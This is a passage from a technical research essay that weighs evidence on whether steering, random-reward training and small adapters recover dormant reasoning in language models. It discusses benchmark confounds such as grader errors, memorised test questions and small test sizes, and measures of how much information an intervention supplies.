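The table gives the most likely readings of each combination, assuming the experimenter has dealt with these problems. The experimenter should decide in advance what counts as flat, as with the margin in a test for harm. The "plain direction" in two of the examples is the CoT-minus-direct direction that He, Xiong and colleagues used as a baseline.

| Length | Accuracy | Likely reading | Example |
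|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | The model writes useful steps, though extra computation or better formatting could contribute | R1-Distill-Llama-8B with features, GSM8K: 66 to 651 tokens, 36.8% to 74.8% |
| Up | Flat | The extra text is padding, comes from a few long outputs, or does not help with these questions | Llama-3.1-8B with features, GPQA: 2 to 43 tokens, 28.7% to 28.2% |
| Up | Down | The model loops, revises correct answers or runs out of tokens | Gemma-3-4B with features, GPQA: 3 to 353 tokens, 30.8% to 21.7% |
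| Flat | Up | The steps or the unwritten computation improved, or the model's preference among answers shifted | Llama-3.1-8B with the plain direction, logic puzzles: 3 tokens both times, 50.8% to 56.0% |
| Flat | Flat | The intervention had no visible effect | Qwen3-4B with the plain direction, GSM8K: 32 tokens both times, 34.5% to 34.6% |
| Flat | Down | The model still writes steps, but they no longer work | Qwen3-4B with features suppressed, logic puzzles: 458 to 401 tokens, 98.8% to 62.8% |
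| Down | Up | The model wastes less text and finishes more often, or has found a shortcut | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B steered against self-checking, MATH-500: 1,547 to 1,008 words, 60.8% to 78.4% |
| Down | Flat | The model did not need the text it dropped | Larger Qwen3 models in Vitenko's test, MATH: 30 to 35% fewer tokens, less than one point lost |
| Down | Down | The model has stopped writing steps it needs | Llama-3.1-8B moved from a CoT to a direct prompt, GSM8K: 234 to 17 tokens, 79.3% to 24.5% |

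Only the first row matches the argument from length, and even there most of the evidence comes from the rise in accuracy. A change in length helps explain how accuracy rose, but without a rise it is weak evidence that the model recovered anything.

### Length in a model that already reasons

If an intervention only switches reasoning on, it should barely change the length of answers that already contain reasoning. He, Xiong and colleagues tested this by strengthening the same features under a CoT prompt. On GSM8K, average length changed by about 7% or less in five of their six main models. The two Qwen3 models may have had little room to write more because of the apparent token limit. The two Llama models and Gemma-3-12B were well below that limit, and their answers became slightly shorter.

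Gemma-3-4B's answers grew by 20%, from 193 tokens to 232, and its accuracy rose from 78.1% to 82.8%. The CoT prompt may not have fully unlocked this model. On the logic puzzles, it scored 50.0% with the CoT prompt, compared with 59.6% with the direct prompt, and strengthening the features raised the CoT score to 80.8%. Longer answers from a model thought to be unlocked can therefore mean that some of its reasoning was still dormant.

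These features acted only on the first token, whereas UNLOCK adds its direction throughout the answer. Continuing to add it after reasoning has begun could keep lengthening the reasoning, as forced "wait" tokens can. If a model's answers average 400 tokens and the limit is 512, a 30% increase would bring the average to 520 without the limit, so many answers would be cut off before the final answer. Measured accuracy would then fall, even though the reasoning might be sound.

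An experimenter can check for this by comparing length-to-answer on questions that the model solves both with and without the intervention, under a limit that few answers reach. The typical ratio of length with the intervention to length without it should be close to 1. If it is much higher and accuracy is unchanged, the model costs more to run for no benefit, and that alone may exceed a developer's margin for harm.

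The ratio should also stay close to 1 on easy questions. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) finds that models can often detect small increases in difficulty among relatively easy questions and reason for longer in response. An intervention that made every answer equally long would override that adjustment, but accuracy on an easy benchmark might not change.

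## What a change in benchmark score shows

A rise in accuracy is better evidence of recovered reasoning than a rise in response length, because the model has to get more answers right. But most scoring programs only compare the final answer with an answer key, so a score can also rise because the model states its answers in a form the program can read, recalls a question from its training data, or guesses correctly. If the starting score was too low, almost any method will appear to help.

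### A low starting score

With UNLOCK, Qwen1.5-7B scored 46.8 points higher on GSM8K than with the direct prompt but 8.4 points lower than with a CoT prompt. Across the 24 model-benchmark pairs for which Balasubramanian and colleagues list their best settings, UNLOCK averages 20.9 points above the direct prompt and 4.0 points below the CoT prompt. It scores higher than the CoT prompt in five pairs, the same in one and lower in 18.

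Steering scored higher than the direct prompt, which shows that it elicited some ability the direct prompt did not. In these experiments, it usually elicited no more than an ordinary CoT prompt does. The mathematics experiments have the stronger baseline because every model in them gets a CoT prompt.

Even one CoT prompt may be a poor baseline, because some models are very sensitive to wording. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) forced several models, none of which could run code, to begin their answers with "Let's solve this using Python." Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 rose from 49.4% to 64.4%, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's fell from 36.8% to 15.2%. In the team's follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, meaningless placeholder text raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 19.4 points over its developers' default prompt and beat every other prompt the team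 compared.

An experimenter should try several prompts on the unsteered model, including an irrelevant one, and use the best as the baseline, because a single prompt can set the baseline too low. The experimenter should choose the best prompt using questions kept out of the final test, since choosing it on the test questions would make the baseline too high.

### Format and opening words

Scoring programs reject many correct answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in automatic grading. One study it cites found that a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers on MATH-500 and accepted no wrong ones. In another, every answer was mathematically identical to the answer key, but four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them. Changing only the method of extracting the final answer can shift MATH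 scores by up to 10 points.

If a model solves half the problems on a test and the checker rejects 10.4% of its correct answers, its measured score is 44.8%. An intervention that only made the model write its answers more conventionally could raise that score to 50%. This 5.2-point gain would be larger than the 4.0 points that UNLOCK added to Qwen3-8B's score on AGIEval Math.

Steering reduced format errors mostly in models with seven billion parameters or fewer, so this could explain UNLOCK's gains mainly in those models. The base version of gemma-3-4B is worth checking because, with the same frozen settings, it gained 10.2 points on Deepmind Math but lost 1.8 on Minerva Math. A change in format could produce that uneven pattern.

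Steering can also make a model less likely to follow the required answer format. The prompts required the final answer to be between a pair of custom tags. Several of the steered answers printed in the paper lack one or both tags, although the unsteered answers to the same questions have them. A strict checker would have marked those steered answers wrong. To separate steering's effect on format from its effect on reasoning, an experimenter can rescore all the answers with a more lenient checker and report how many had no readable final answer before and after steering.

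The steered models also opened their answers in fewer ways, often with "To solve the" or "Step 1:". In other models, forcing a single opening word such as "To" or "Alright" has produced about a third of the gain from reinforcement learning. One control is to start the unsteered model's answers with the steered model's most common opening. If accuracy rises as much, the direction works by changing the opening. That would still count as recovering a dormant ability, but there would be little reason to think that the direction represents mathematical reasoning. The reverse control is to begin steering only after about the first ten tokens, so that it can affect the rest of the answer but not the opening.

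### A right answer without sound working

The fourth-root problem from UNLOCK's mathematics experiments shows how a score can rise while the visible reasoning gets worse. The fourth root of 1,134,508,901 is about 183.53, so the nearest integer is 184.

After narrowing the root to between 183 and 184, the unsteered model chose 183 on the ground that 183⁴ is closer to the target than 184⁴. Its own figures contradict this:

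1,134,508,901 − 1,121,088,121 = 13,420,780

1,146,617,616 − 1,134,508,901 = 12,108,715

The model calculated both fourth powers slightly wrong, but 184⁴ is closer with either its values or the correct ones. The model had a workable method and failed at the last comparison.

The steered model gave a figure of 183.57, which it attributed to a calculator it did not have. The figure is about 0.04 too high but rounds to 184, so the benchmark records one more correct answer. An error of the same size in the other direction would have given 183.49, which rounds to the wrong answer, 183.

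The steered model invented a tool, but that does not prove it guessed the number. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes Python code and then writes the "output" itself. In an example from Shao and colleagues, it gave the square root of 117 as 10.816653826391969, which is correct to the last digit. Models can evidently do some arithmetic without showing it, and the steered model may have worked out an approximate answer this way.

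Changing the numbers would help show whether a correct answer came from lucky rounding. The fourth root of 1,133,079,139 is about 183.47, so the right answer becomes 183. A model that again overestimated by 0.04 would get 183.51, round to 184 and be marked wrong. Over a few hundred such variants, lucky rounding would average out. Where variants are hard to write, a person or a second model can check whether the written steps support the answer. Checking the steps matters most when scores are low. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama-3.1-8B solved only one problem on AIME 2025, and its reasoning there was faulty.

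### Gains from random rewards

Shao and colleagues produced large gains with training that contained no information about which answers were right. They used GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes a group of answers to each question and a program rewards some of them. Training then makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. The program normally rewards correct answers, but Shao and colleagues replaced this rule with progressively worse ones. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training, for 300 steps with each rule.

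| Rule for giving the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The answer is correct | 29.1 |
| The answer matches the model's own majority answer | 27.1 |
| The answer matches a chosen wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| The answer appears in a box, right or wrong | 13.8 |

Assigning rewards at random produced almost three quarters of the gain from rewarding correct answers. On AIME 2024, random rewards and rewards for wrong answers each added 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for rewarding correct answers. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than all the models in the study, every kind of reward except rewarding correct answers changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. The scores of Llama and OLMo-2 models mostly stayed level or fell with random rewards and rewards for wrong answers.

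Much of the gain came from the model writing Python code more often, which it already did in most answers. Before training, 65.0% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers contained code. The model was right in 60.9% of those and in 28.0% of the rest. (One table in the paper prints 35.0% instead of 28.0%, but only 28.0% agrees with the overall score.) Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, this alone would have raised the score by about 10 points, almost half of the gain.

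Forcing the Python opening raised the score by 15 points without any training, which supports this account. But when Shao and colleagues rewarded chosen wrong answers only if they contained no Python, the model gained as much on MATH-500 as before, so writing code was one of several useful behaviors.

Random rewards can strengthen habits because of a detail of GRPO called clipping, which limits how far one round of training moves a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token that starts at 50% has a lower limit of 40% and an upper limit of 60%. Under random rewards, the upward and downward pushes cancel out between these limits, but a net upward push remains below the lower limit and a net downward push remains above the upper one. These two corrections balance for this token, but a token that starts at 85% has limits of 68% and 102%. Its probability can never reach 102%, so only the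 upward correction applies. Over many rounds, the model does more of what it already does most often. When Shao and colleagues removed the clipping, the reliable gain disappeared.

These gains complicate the usual interpretation of benchmark scores, but they are not evidence against recovery. Rewards assigned by coin flip cannot teach a model mathematics, so whatever raised the score must have been in the model beforehand, though it was not necessarily reasoning.

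### Memorised test questions

Wu and colleagues argue that the change in score came mostly from memory. They gave models the first 60% of each test question and checked whether the model could supply the rest word for word. In one case, they supplied only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B completed the question, which was about when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and then solved it.

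| Benchmark (questions) | Completed by Qwen2.5-Math-7B (%) | Completed by Llama-3.1-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (500) | 54.6 | 3.8 |
| AMC (83) | 42.2 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 (30) | 20.0 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 (30) | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Minerva Math (272) | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 (100) | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 questions, but 2.0% of those from LiveMathBench, which came out after the model. This difference is hard to explain unless some of the older questions were in the training data. Wu and colleagues report similar results for Qwen3.

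They then built a test that could not have been in any model's training data. They generated arithmetic expressions of 1 to 20 steps from random integers, fractions, squares and cubes, then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of them and tested it on 300 others. Exact answers such as 8586.00036544592 are almost impossible to match, so they gave partial credit for close answers. Correct rewards improved the model steadily, while random and wrong rewards gave small and unstable gains at best. Rewarding only bad answers made its performance collapse.

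They conclude that memory explains the gains on MATH-500. The experiment does not quite isolate memory, because the new test differs from MATH-500 in other ways. It uses long calculations with no problem to interpret, and it gives graded rewards instead of all-or-nothing ones. A better control would use new competition problems of the same kind as the old ones. AIME 2025, where the results were weak, comes closer to that but has only 30 questions.

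Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a base model, and the official chat template substantially lowers its score. When Wu and colleagues ran the untrained model without the template and with greedy decoding, it scored close to the level that training had appeared to reach. Much of the apparent improvement therefore came from the model getting used to the template.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) replies that its training data does not overlap with the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math, but this does not address Wu and colleagues' evidence, which concerns the test questions. The paper also links training on random rewards to changes in entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over possible tokens. Gupta and Joshi describe another explanation, that strong models benefit because clipping is too weak to matter, and that gains also appear outside the Qwen family.

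*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found that wrong rewards improved Qwen3-8B but not LLaMA-3.1-8B or OLMo-2-7B, and attributed this to memorised answers. But Qwen3-8B started from a much higher score, so its strength could also explain the difference. Its ability to complete truncated questions changed less with training than Qwen2.5-Math-7B's.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two checkpoints, or saved versions, of OLMo-2 on exactly the same answers with the same random rewards, and one gained more on average than the other. The number of accidentally rewarded correct answers was identical, so the quality of the answers cannot by itself explain which models benefit. Something in the model being trained must matter too. Gupta and Joshi, writing in October 2026, consider the question open.

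UNLOCK's tests would be worth repeating on questions newer than the model, because steering could improve a model's recall of memorised solutions, just as training on random rewards may do. Two of UNLOCK's results are harder to explain this way. Qwen3-14B made a small gain on Minerva Math, a benchmark where Wu and colleagues found almost no memorised questions in Qwen2.5 models. On GSM8K, gemma-2-9B and OLMo-2-7B made large gains, and neither is a Qwen model, though nobody appears to have run the truncated-question test on those models with that benchmark.

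The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends random rewards as a routine control. The equivalent control for steering is a random direction, translated between models in the same way as the direction being tested. Both directions should also get the same search for good settings, because the best of many random interventions can score fairly well.

### Small tests and seeds

Each of AIME's 30 questions is worth 3.3 points. If a model's true accuracy on such questions is 10%, its score on one test of 30 has a standard error of

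√(0.1 × 0.9 / 30) = 5.5 points

so scores from 0% to about 20% would be unremarkable. Two versions of a model that differ by ten points on AIME may not differ at all.

Researchers often run the test many times and average the scores, which reduces the random variation from sampling tokens. If a model has an even chance of solving each of 30 questions, the standard error from sampling is 9.1 points for one run and 2.3 for the average of 16. Averaging doesn't reduce the variation from the choice of questions, so another year's 30 could still give a different result.

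The random seed is a further source of chance in training. It determines the order of the data and which answers the model samples during training. When Shao and colleagues trained on random rewards without clipping, the model improved or worsened depending on the seed. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, 5 of 10 runs that differed only in their seed collapsed. Gupta and Joshi warn that several central results in the field are each based on a single seed.

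UNLOCK has no training seed, and its mathematics experiments used greedy decoding, which gives the same answer every time. The equivalent of a seed is the sample of questions used to compute the direction. The best setting for gemma-2-9B on SVAMP used only four questions, and another four might have given a different direction. Repeating the procedure with ten different samples would show how much the result depends on the sample.

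### Settings chosen on one test and used on others

An experimenter who tries many settings will find some that score well by luck. A separate test set gives an unbiased score for the best settings, but only on that kind of question. Keeping those settings fixed and testing them on a different benchmark is a harder test.

In October 2026, Cai, Hu and colleagues ran this test on several steering methods in *RealControlBench*. They computed directions by comparing GPT-5.1's correct solutions to 160 MATH500 problems with the steered model's own attempts. They chose the layer and strength using 60 other problems, then evaluated once on the remaining 280 and, without changing anything, on AMC 2023 and AIME 2024. Two of the methods, CAA and LAT, closely resemble UNLOCK's two ways of computing a direction, but they don't transfer the direction between models. CAA uses the average difference, and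 LAT uses the main component of the differences.

The table gives the number of correct answers on MATH500 (out of 280), AMC 2023 (out of 40) and AIME 2024 (out of 30), in that order.

| Method | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Gemma-2-9B-it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 228, 24, 3 | 136, 10, 2 | 141, 5, 0 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 222, 23, 6 | 146, 9, 2 | 134, 3, 0 |
| CAA | 235, 24, 3 | 129, 12, 3 | 141, 5, 0 |
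| PCA | 235, 24, 7 | 137, 11, 3 | 143, 5, 0 |
| LAT | 232, 24, 8 | 139, 14, 1 | 139, 6, 0 |
| Linear probe | 236, 24, 5 | 145, 11, 1 | 143, 5, 0 |
| ITI | 233, 23, 7 | 133, 12, 1 | 142, 6, 0 |

Few improvements held across benchmarks. All five methods raised Qwen3-8B's score on MATH500, but none raised it on AMC 2023. PCA on Llama was the only combination of method and model that improved all three benchmark scores, each by one question. Llama scored higher on MATH500 with a plain instruction than with any steering method, but the instruction lowered the other two models' scores.

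The most striking result is Qwen3-8B's rise on AIME 2024 from 10.0% to 26.7% with LAT, a gain of five correct answers. Even if the model still got its three original answers right with steering, a change this lopsided would occur by chance about one time in 16, and choosing the best of five methods makes a chance gain more likely. The baseline is also suspect, because the same model scored 24% on these questions in Wang, Yang and colleagues' tests, even in no-think mode. The gap suggests that the test conditions held the model back, in which case steering may have recovered only what a better setup would have given.

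UNLOCK's frozen settings did better, raising Qwen3-14B's scores by 10.2, 3.6, 4.5 and 7.3 points on the four benchmarks in the task-agnostic experiments. This may be because Balasubramanian and colleagues steered base models, while Cai and colleagues steered post-trained ones, which probably had less unused ability to bring out. If so, UNLOCK's gains should be smaller on models that already reason well, which is consistent with its results on Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B under a direct prompt.

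### Scores that would count as strong evidence

One pair of before and after scores cannot rule out all these explanations, but a set of scores from the same locked model could rule out most of them. The example below uses invented numbers for a test of 1,500 questions written after the model's training ended, with all settings fixed beforehand.

| Condition | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 12 |
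| Direct prompt with the best of many random directions | 14 |
| Direct prompt with the steered model's usual opening | 31 |
| Direct prompt with the intervention | 60 |
| Best of several ordinary prompts | 62 |
| Best ordinary prompt with the intervention | 67 |

The random directions show that disturbing the model is not enough to produce the gain. The forced opening accounts for 19 of the 48 points gained, and recovered reasoning is the most likely explanation for the other 29. The intervention alone does no better than a good prompt, so it has so far revealed nothing that prompting could not.

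The last row is the most informative. If the intervention changes 15% of the answers, the five points it adds to the best prompt's score have a 95% interval of about ±1.9 points, so chance is an unlikely cause. The model would have shown an ability that no prompt in the comparison elicited.

The case would be stronger if the gain stayed about the same when the experimenter changed the numbers in the questions or used a more lenient checker. The gain should also appear in more than one model family and with several samples of the questions used to compute the direction. In the extra correct answers, the written steps should usually support the result, a test the fourth-root answer would fail.

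UNLOCK's CoT experiments provide the direct-prompt scores with and without the intervention, and a score for one ordinary prompt instead of the best of several. Its mathematics experiments provide the last two rows, again using a single prompt, and on older questions. Both sets of experiments omit the random-direction and forced-opening controls, even though these require no training.

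## Telling a recovered ability from a newly taught one

Controls can show that a gain in reasoning is real without showing where it came from. The model may have had the ability all along, or the intervention may have supplied it through the correct answers used in training or information from another model. Scores alone cannot distinguish these cases, because a model with a dormant ability and a model that lacks it can start at the same low score and finish at the same high one.

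The difference between recovering an ability and teaching a new one matters most when the ability is dangerous. Recovering an ability the model already has may take little data and computing power, whereas teaching a new one takes more of both. So a tester who mistakes a dormant ability for an absent one will underestimate how easily others could bring it out.

### Dormant and absent reasoning in gemma-2

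UNLOCK and the CoT prompt both greatly raise gemma-2-9B's GSM8K score but barely raise gemma-2-2B's. The table shows the scores for these two models and two smaller ones.

| Target (source) | Direct prompt (%) | With UNLOCK (%) | CoT prompt (%) | Post-trained, CoT prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-2-9B (2B) | 3.0 | 60.1 | 66.6 | 87.6 |
| gemma-2-2B (9B) | 5.8 | 9.5 | 13.3 | 60.3 |
| OLMo-2-1B (7B) | 5.5 | 20.5 | 35.0 | 63.7 |
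| Qwen2.5-1.5B (7B) | 11.1 | 59.7 | 67.5 | 65.0 |

Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that UNLOCK, like prompting, can bring out a dormant ability but cannot introduce an absent one. The source of each direction supports this conclusion. Gemma-2-9B made its large gain using a direction from the weaker model, while gemma-2-2B gained only 3.7 points using one from a model that reasons far better. If the direction carried the skill itself, we would expect the stronger model's direction to produce the larger gain.

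In the gemma comparison, though, the smaller target also had the larger source, so either its size or the transfer from a larger model to a smaller one could explain the poor result. The other two rows make both explanations unlikely. OLMo-2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B are smaller than gemma-2-2B and also took their directions from larger models, yet they gained 15.0 and 48.6 points. Unlike them, gemma-2-2B barely benefits from the CoT prompt.

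UNLOCK and the CoT prompt are not independent tests, because UNLOCK computes its direction from that same prompt. If the prompt's wording suits gemma-2-2B badly, both will fail. A prompt with several worked examples might do better. Poor translation between models could also explain UNLOCK's failure, though not the prompt's. Sudakov and colleagues found that translations involving gemma-2-2B were consistently poor.

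It is also unclear what gemma-2-2B lacks. If a problem takes four steps and the model must get all of them right, a model that gets each step right 60% of the time solves 0.6⁴, or 13%, of such problems. At 90% per step, it solves 66%. These are close to the two gemma models' scores with the CoT prompt, so the smaller model could be writing steps as readily as the larger one but making more mistakes in them, although UNLOCK did lengthen its answers. If so, post-training would only have had to raise its accuracy per step from 60% to 88% for it to score 60.3% on the test, and a moderate improvement in arithmetic would look like a new ability.

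Balasubramanian and colleagues take the gap between the base and post-trained gemma-2 models as evidence that these models learned step-by-step reasoning in post-training. That explanation fits the 2B model better than the 9B, whose base version, given a CoT prompt, already reaches three quarters of the post-trained version's score.

It would help to steer both gemma models with a direction from the same third model. Qwen1.5-14B's direction has already brought the 9B to 60.5%, so only the 2B still needs to be tested with it. An experimenter could then read the 2B's steered answers to see whether it fails to write steps or writes them badly.

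### Steering on a trained model's schedule

A different approach is to rebuild a reasoning model's performance from its base model and see which added parts are necessary. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* for nine pairs, each a base model and a "thinking model" trained to reason at length before it answers.

They first sorted the thinking model's sentences by function. They had the model answer about 12,000 questions, averaged its activations over each of about 430,000 sentences, and trained a very small sparse autoencoder on the averages. This produced 5 to 15 categories per model, such as breaking a problem down, performing a calculation or stating the answer.

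Next, they trained one steering vector in the base model for each category. They fed the thinking model's text to the base model and found the places where the base model would have chosen a different next token. At those places, they adjusted the vector for the relevant category to make the thinking model's token more likely. At the same time, they trained a small network to set the strength of the vectors.

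The finished hybrid runs both models side by side. If they would choose the same next token, the hybrid writes it. Otherwise, the program uses the thinking model's activations to determine the category and adds that category's vector to the base model's activations, and the base model then chooses the token.

The results depended on how the thinking model had learned to reason. The Open-Reasoner-Zero project trained four of the thinking models by reinforcement learning on a base model's own attempts. Their hybrids recovered about 76% of the gap on average across GSM8K, MATH500 and another 1,000 MATH problems. Hybrids for the other five pairs recovered an average of 11%. One of those pairs used QwQ-32B, which Alibaba trained first on demonstrations and then by reinforcement learning. The other four used models trained only to imitate DeepSeek-R1, a process called distillation, and their hybrids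 averaged about 8.5%.

The cleanest comparison uses three thinking models that all started from Qwen2.5-32B. These are their MATH500 scores.

| Thinking model | Training | Base (%) | Hybrid (%) | Thinking (%) | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 60% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 15% |
| QwQ-32B | Both | 60.9 | 66.3 | 98.3 | 14% |

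Venhoff and colleagues infer that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use operations it already has, while distillation teaches it new ones. Fifteen steering vectors cannot contain the solutions to hundreds of problems, and steering was applied to only 5 to 12% of tokens in the reinforcement-trained pairs, so the base model must have supplied the mathematics.

The timing of the steering came from the thinking model, however, and recovery depended heavily on it. Venhoff and colleagues tested this on two of the reinforcement-trained pairs, whose hybrids recovered about 77% of the gap. When they chose categories at random but steered at the same places, recovery fell to 20–28%. When they steered at random places, recovery was 28% in the 32B model and −8% in the 1.5B model. Random vectors made both models worse than no steering.

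Such sparse steering may carry enough information to dictate correct answers, although Venhoff and colleagues argue that it carries too little. In an answer of 500 tokens with 30 steered places and 15 categories, each choice of category can carry up to 3.9 bits, or 117 in all, and the choice of places can carry about 160 more. A whole number below 1,000 needs only ten bits. The base model would have to decode such a message, which is improbable, but steering could also leak information more simply. Each disagreement indicates that the thinking model, which solves far more of these problems, would not have written what the base model was about to write.

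One of their examples shows how that could help. The task is to find the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c| when |ax² + bx + c| ≤ 1 for every x from 0 to 1. The unsteered base model got it wrong. The hybrid first arrived at 1, wrote that this was an underestimate, then tried a = 8, b = −8 and c = 1 and reached the correct answer, 17. No category vector contains those three numbers, but if the thinking model's output differed just as the base model was about to accept 1, the steering would have given a useful hint that 1 was wrong.

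A stricter test would train a small classifier to choose the categories from the base model's own activations, then remove the thinking model. If the hybrid still did well on new questions, the base model would have lacked only what the classifier had learned. The current experiment supports the claim that the base model has the operations, but it doesn't show that the base model has the whole ability, since a model that can check its work will still fail if it doesn't do so at the right moment.

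Part of the 76% may also come from the prompt. The base models and hybrids received only "Answer the following question", while the thinking models were told to reason step by step. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 51.9% with the plain prompt and 68.1% as a hybrid. Balasubramanian and colleagues got 67.5% from the same base model with a CoT prompt alone. Their scoring and token limit were different, but the vectors may have added little on this benchmark beyond what a CoT prompt would have. The comparison between training methods at 32B does not have this problem, because all three cases used the same base model and prompt.

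The low figures for distilled models are harder to interpret. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their vectors may have failed to capture what distillation changed. In the Qwen2.5-14B pair, over 99% of the steering on GSM8K came from two categories, restating the problem and comments such as "wait", neither of which involves calculation. A better set of categories might have recovered more.

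These results are also relevant to UNLOCK's mathematics experiments. Qwen3-4B, the source of the best-known direction, learned to reason by imitating larger models, so on Venhoff and colleagues' account its abilities should be hard to bring out in a base model. The two studies found fairly similar gains in points. UNLOCK raised Qwen3-14B's scores by 3.6 to 10.2 points, and the distilled hybrid raised Qwen2.5-14B's by 4.4 to 6.1. The studies differ far more in the share of the gap recovered, largely because UNLOCK's post-trained reference score was probably too low.

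### How much information an intervention supplies

A small intervention can supply only a limited amount of information, so a large gain from one suggests that most of the ability was already there. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the gap between a pre-trained model and a fully fine-tuned one, while recovering 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters. In a project described by MATS, a research training programme, researchers added a minimal adapter to Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and recovered 73 to 90% of the reasoning performance that full fine-tuning gave.

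The strength of this evidence depends on how much a parameter can store. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured 3.95 bits per parameter for full fine-tuning. At that rate, 100 parameters could hold about 400 bits, or fifty characters of plain text, which is too little to teach arithmetic to a model that lacks it. Ten thousand parameters could hold about 5,000 characters, enough for a fair amount of instruction. The first half of the gap is therefore better evidence of a dormant ability than the rest.

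Storage capacity is only an upper limit. To measure how much a model actually learns from its training examples, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) propose excess description length (EDL) in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*. EDL treats prediction as compression. Suppose two people have identical copies of a model and the same list of questions, but only one has the answers. That person sends them to the other in a code based on the model's predictions. An answer to which the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to send, so an answer with probability 1/2 takes one bit and an answer with probability 1/16 takes four. After each answer, both people train their copies on it, and the next answers usually take fewer bits.

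EDL is the total cost of sending the answers minus what the fully trained model would need for the same number of new ones:

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n · L_final

Here ℓᵢ is the model's loss on answer i just before it trains on that answer, and L_final is the trained model's average loss on new questions. The difference is the amount of information about the task that the model has learned from the examples and can use elsewhere.

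Suppose two models start with a loss of 4 bits per answer and finish at 0.5, so the probability they give to a right answer rises from about 6% to about 71%. In the first model, the ability is dormant. Its loss is 4 bits on the first answer, 1 bit on the second, and 0.5 bits on each of the next six. In the second model, the ability is absent, and the model needs 1,000 examples, with an average loss of 2 bits per example.

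| | Dormant | Absent |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | 8 | 1,000 |
| Total cost of answers (bits) | 8 | 2,000 |
| Cost for the trained model (bits) | 8 × 0.5 = 4 | 1,000 × 0.5 = 500 |
| EDL (bits) | 4 | 1,500 |

The two models' scores before and after training would look the same, but the second absorbed 375 times as much information.

EDL per example also changes differently for recovered and newly taught abilities as the number of examples grows. The first model has learned everything useful after two examples, so its total EDL stays at 4 bits, and its EDL per example falls from 2 bits after two examples to 0.5 after eight and 0.04 after a hundred. When an ability is absent, EDL per example can rise at first, because early examples help little until the model has seen the other parts of the task. If a task requires ten separate facts and each example shows one at random, the model needs about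 29 examples on average to see them all.

EDL doesn't count training that teaches nothing general. For example, a model can memorise random answers without predicting new ones any better, so its EDL should be about zero. But EDL depends on the training method, so comparisons between models must keep the method fixed. It also doesn't show whether a model improved its predictions by learning a shortcut or by learning to reason.

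### How learning a format can mislead

Format is one such source of confusion. Donoway and colleagues describe a toy model in which a task has two parts, putting the answer in a fixed form and finding the answer. The first is easy to learn and the second is hard, so training progresses quickly at first and then slowly.

Suppose each answer begins with "The answer is", which takes the model 6 bits to encode the first time and none afterwards. Learning the phrase adds 6 bits to total EDL, or 3 bits per example after two examples and 0.6 after ten. This steady fall looks like the sign of a dormant ability, even if the model has not yet learned any mathematics. If the model then starts to learn mathematics, EDL per example rises again, and an experimenter who stopped early would have wrongly concluded that the ability was dormant. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend counting only the bits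 for the answer itself.

### Experiments with known starting abilities

These signatures need testing on models whose abilities the experimenter already knows. Donoway and colleagues preview such experiments on several families of models. In one experiment, they first taught a model a skill, such as multiplication written with a new operator, and then measured how much information it needed for a task that uses the skill. The teaching cut the information needed by a factor of roughly 10 to 100, and the pattern changed from that of an absent ability to that of a dormant one. This result is the most persuasive because the same task changed category only when the model's prior knowledge did.

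*Bits That Count* (ICML 2026) reports experiments with EDL on arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. It finds that when a model already has an ability, a few bits, sometimes from a single example, can unlock a large share of its maximum performance. Teaching a model an ability it lacks to a comparable level takes orders of magnitude more bits.

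The same comparison could settle the question about gemma-2-2B. An experimenter would fine-tune both gemma base models on growing sets of worked solutions and compare their learning curves. If the small model needed only a few examples, the CoT prompt would have failed to elicit an ability the model already had.

EDL does not apply directly to UNLOCK, which trains nothing, but we can still ask where UNLOCK's information comes from. The experimenter uses known answers only to choose the settings, and picking the best of 1,000 combinations supplies at most ten bits. The rest comes from the two models' activations. In the rank-1 experiment on gemma-2-9B and SVAMP, the source's reasoning direction supplied only a choice of sign, or one bit per layer, so the large gain is hard to explain unless the ability was dormant. The mathematics directions may contain much more information from training,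 because they come from post-trained models.

### What happens to models that hide nothing

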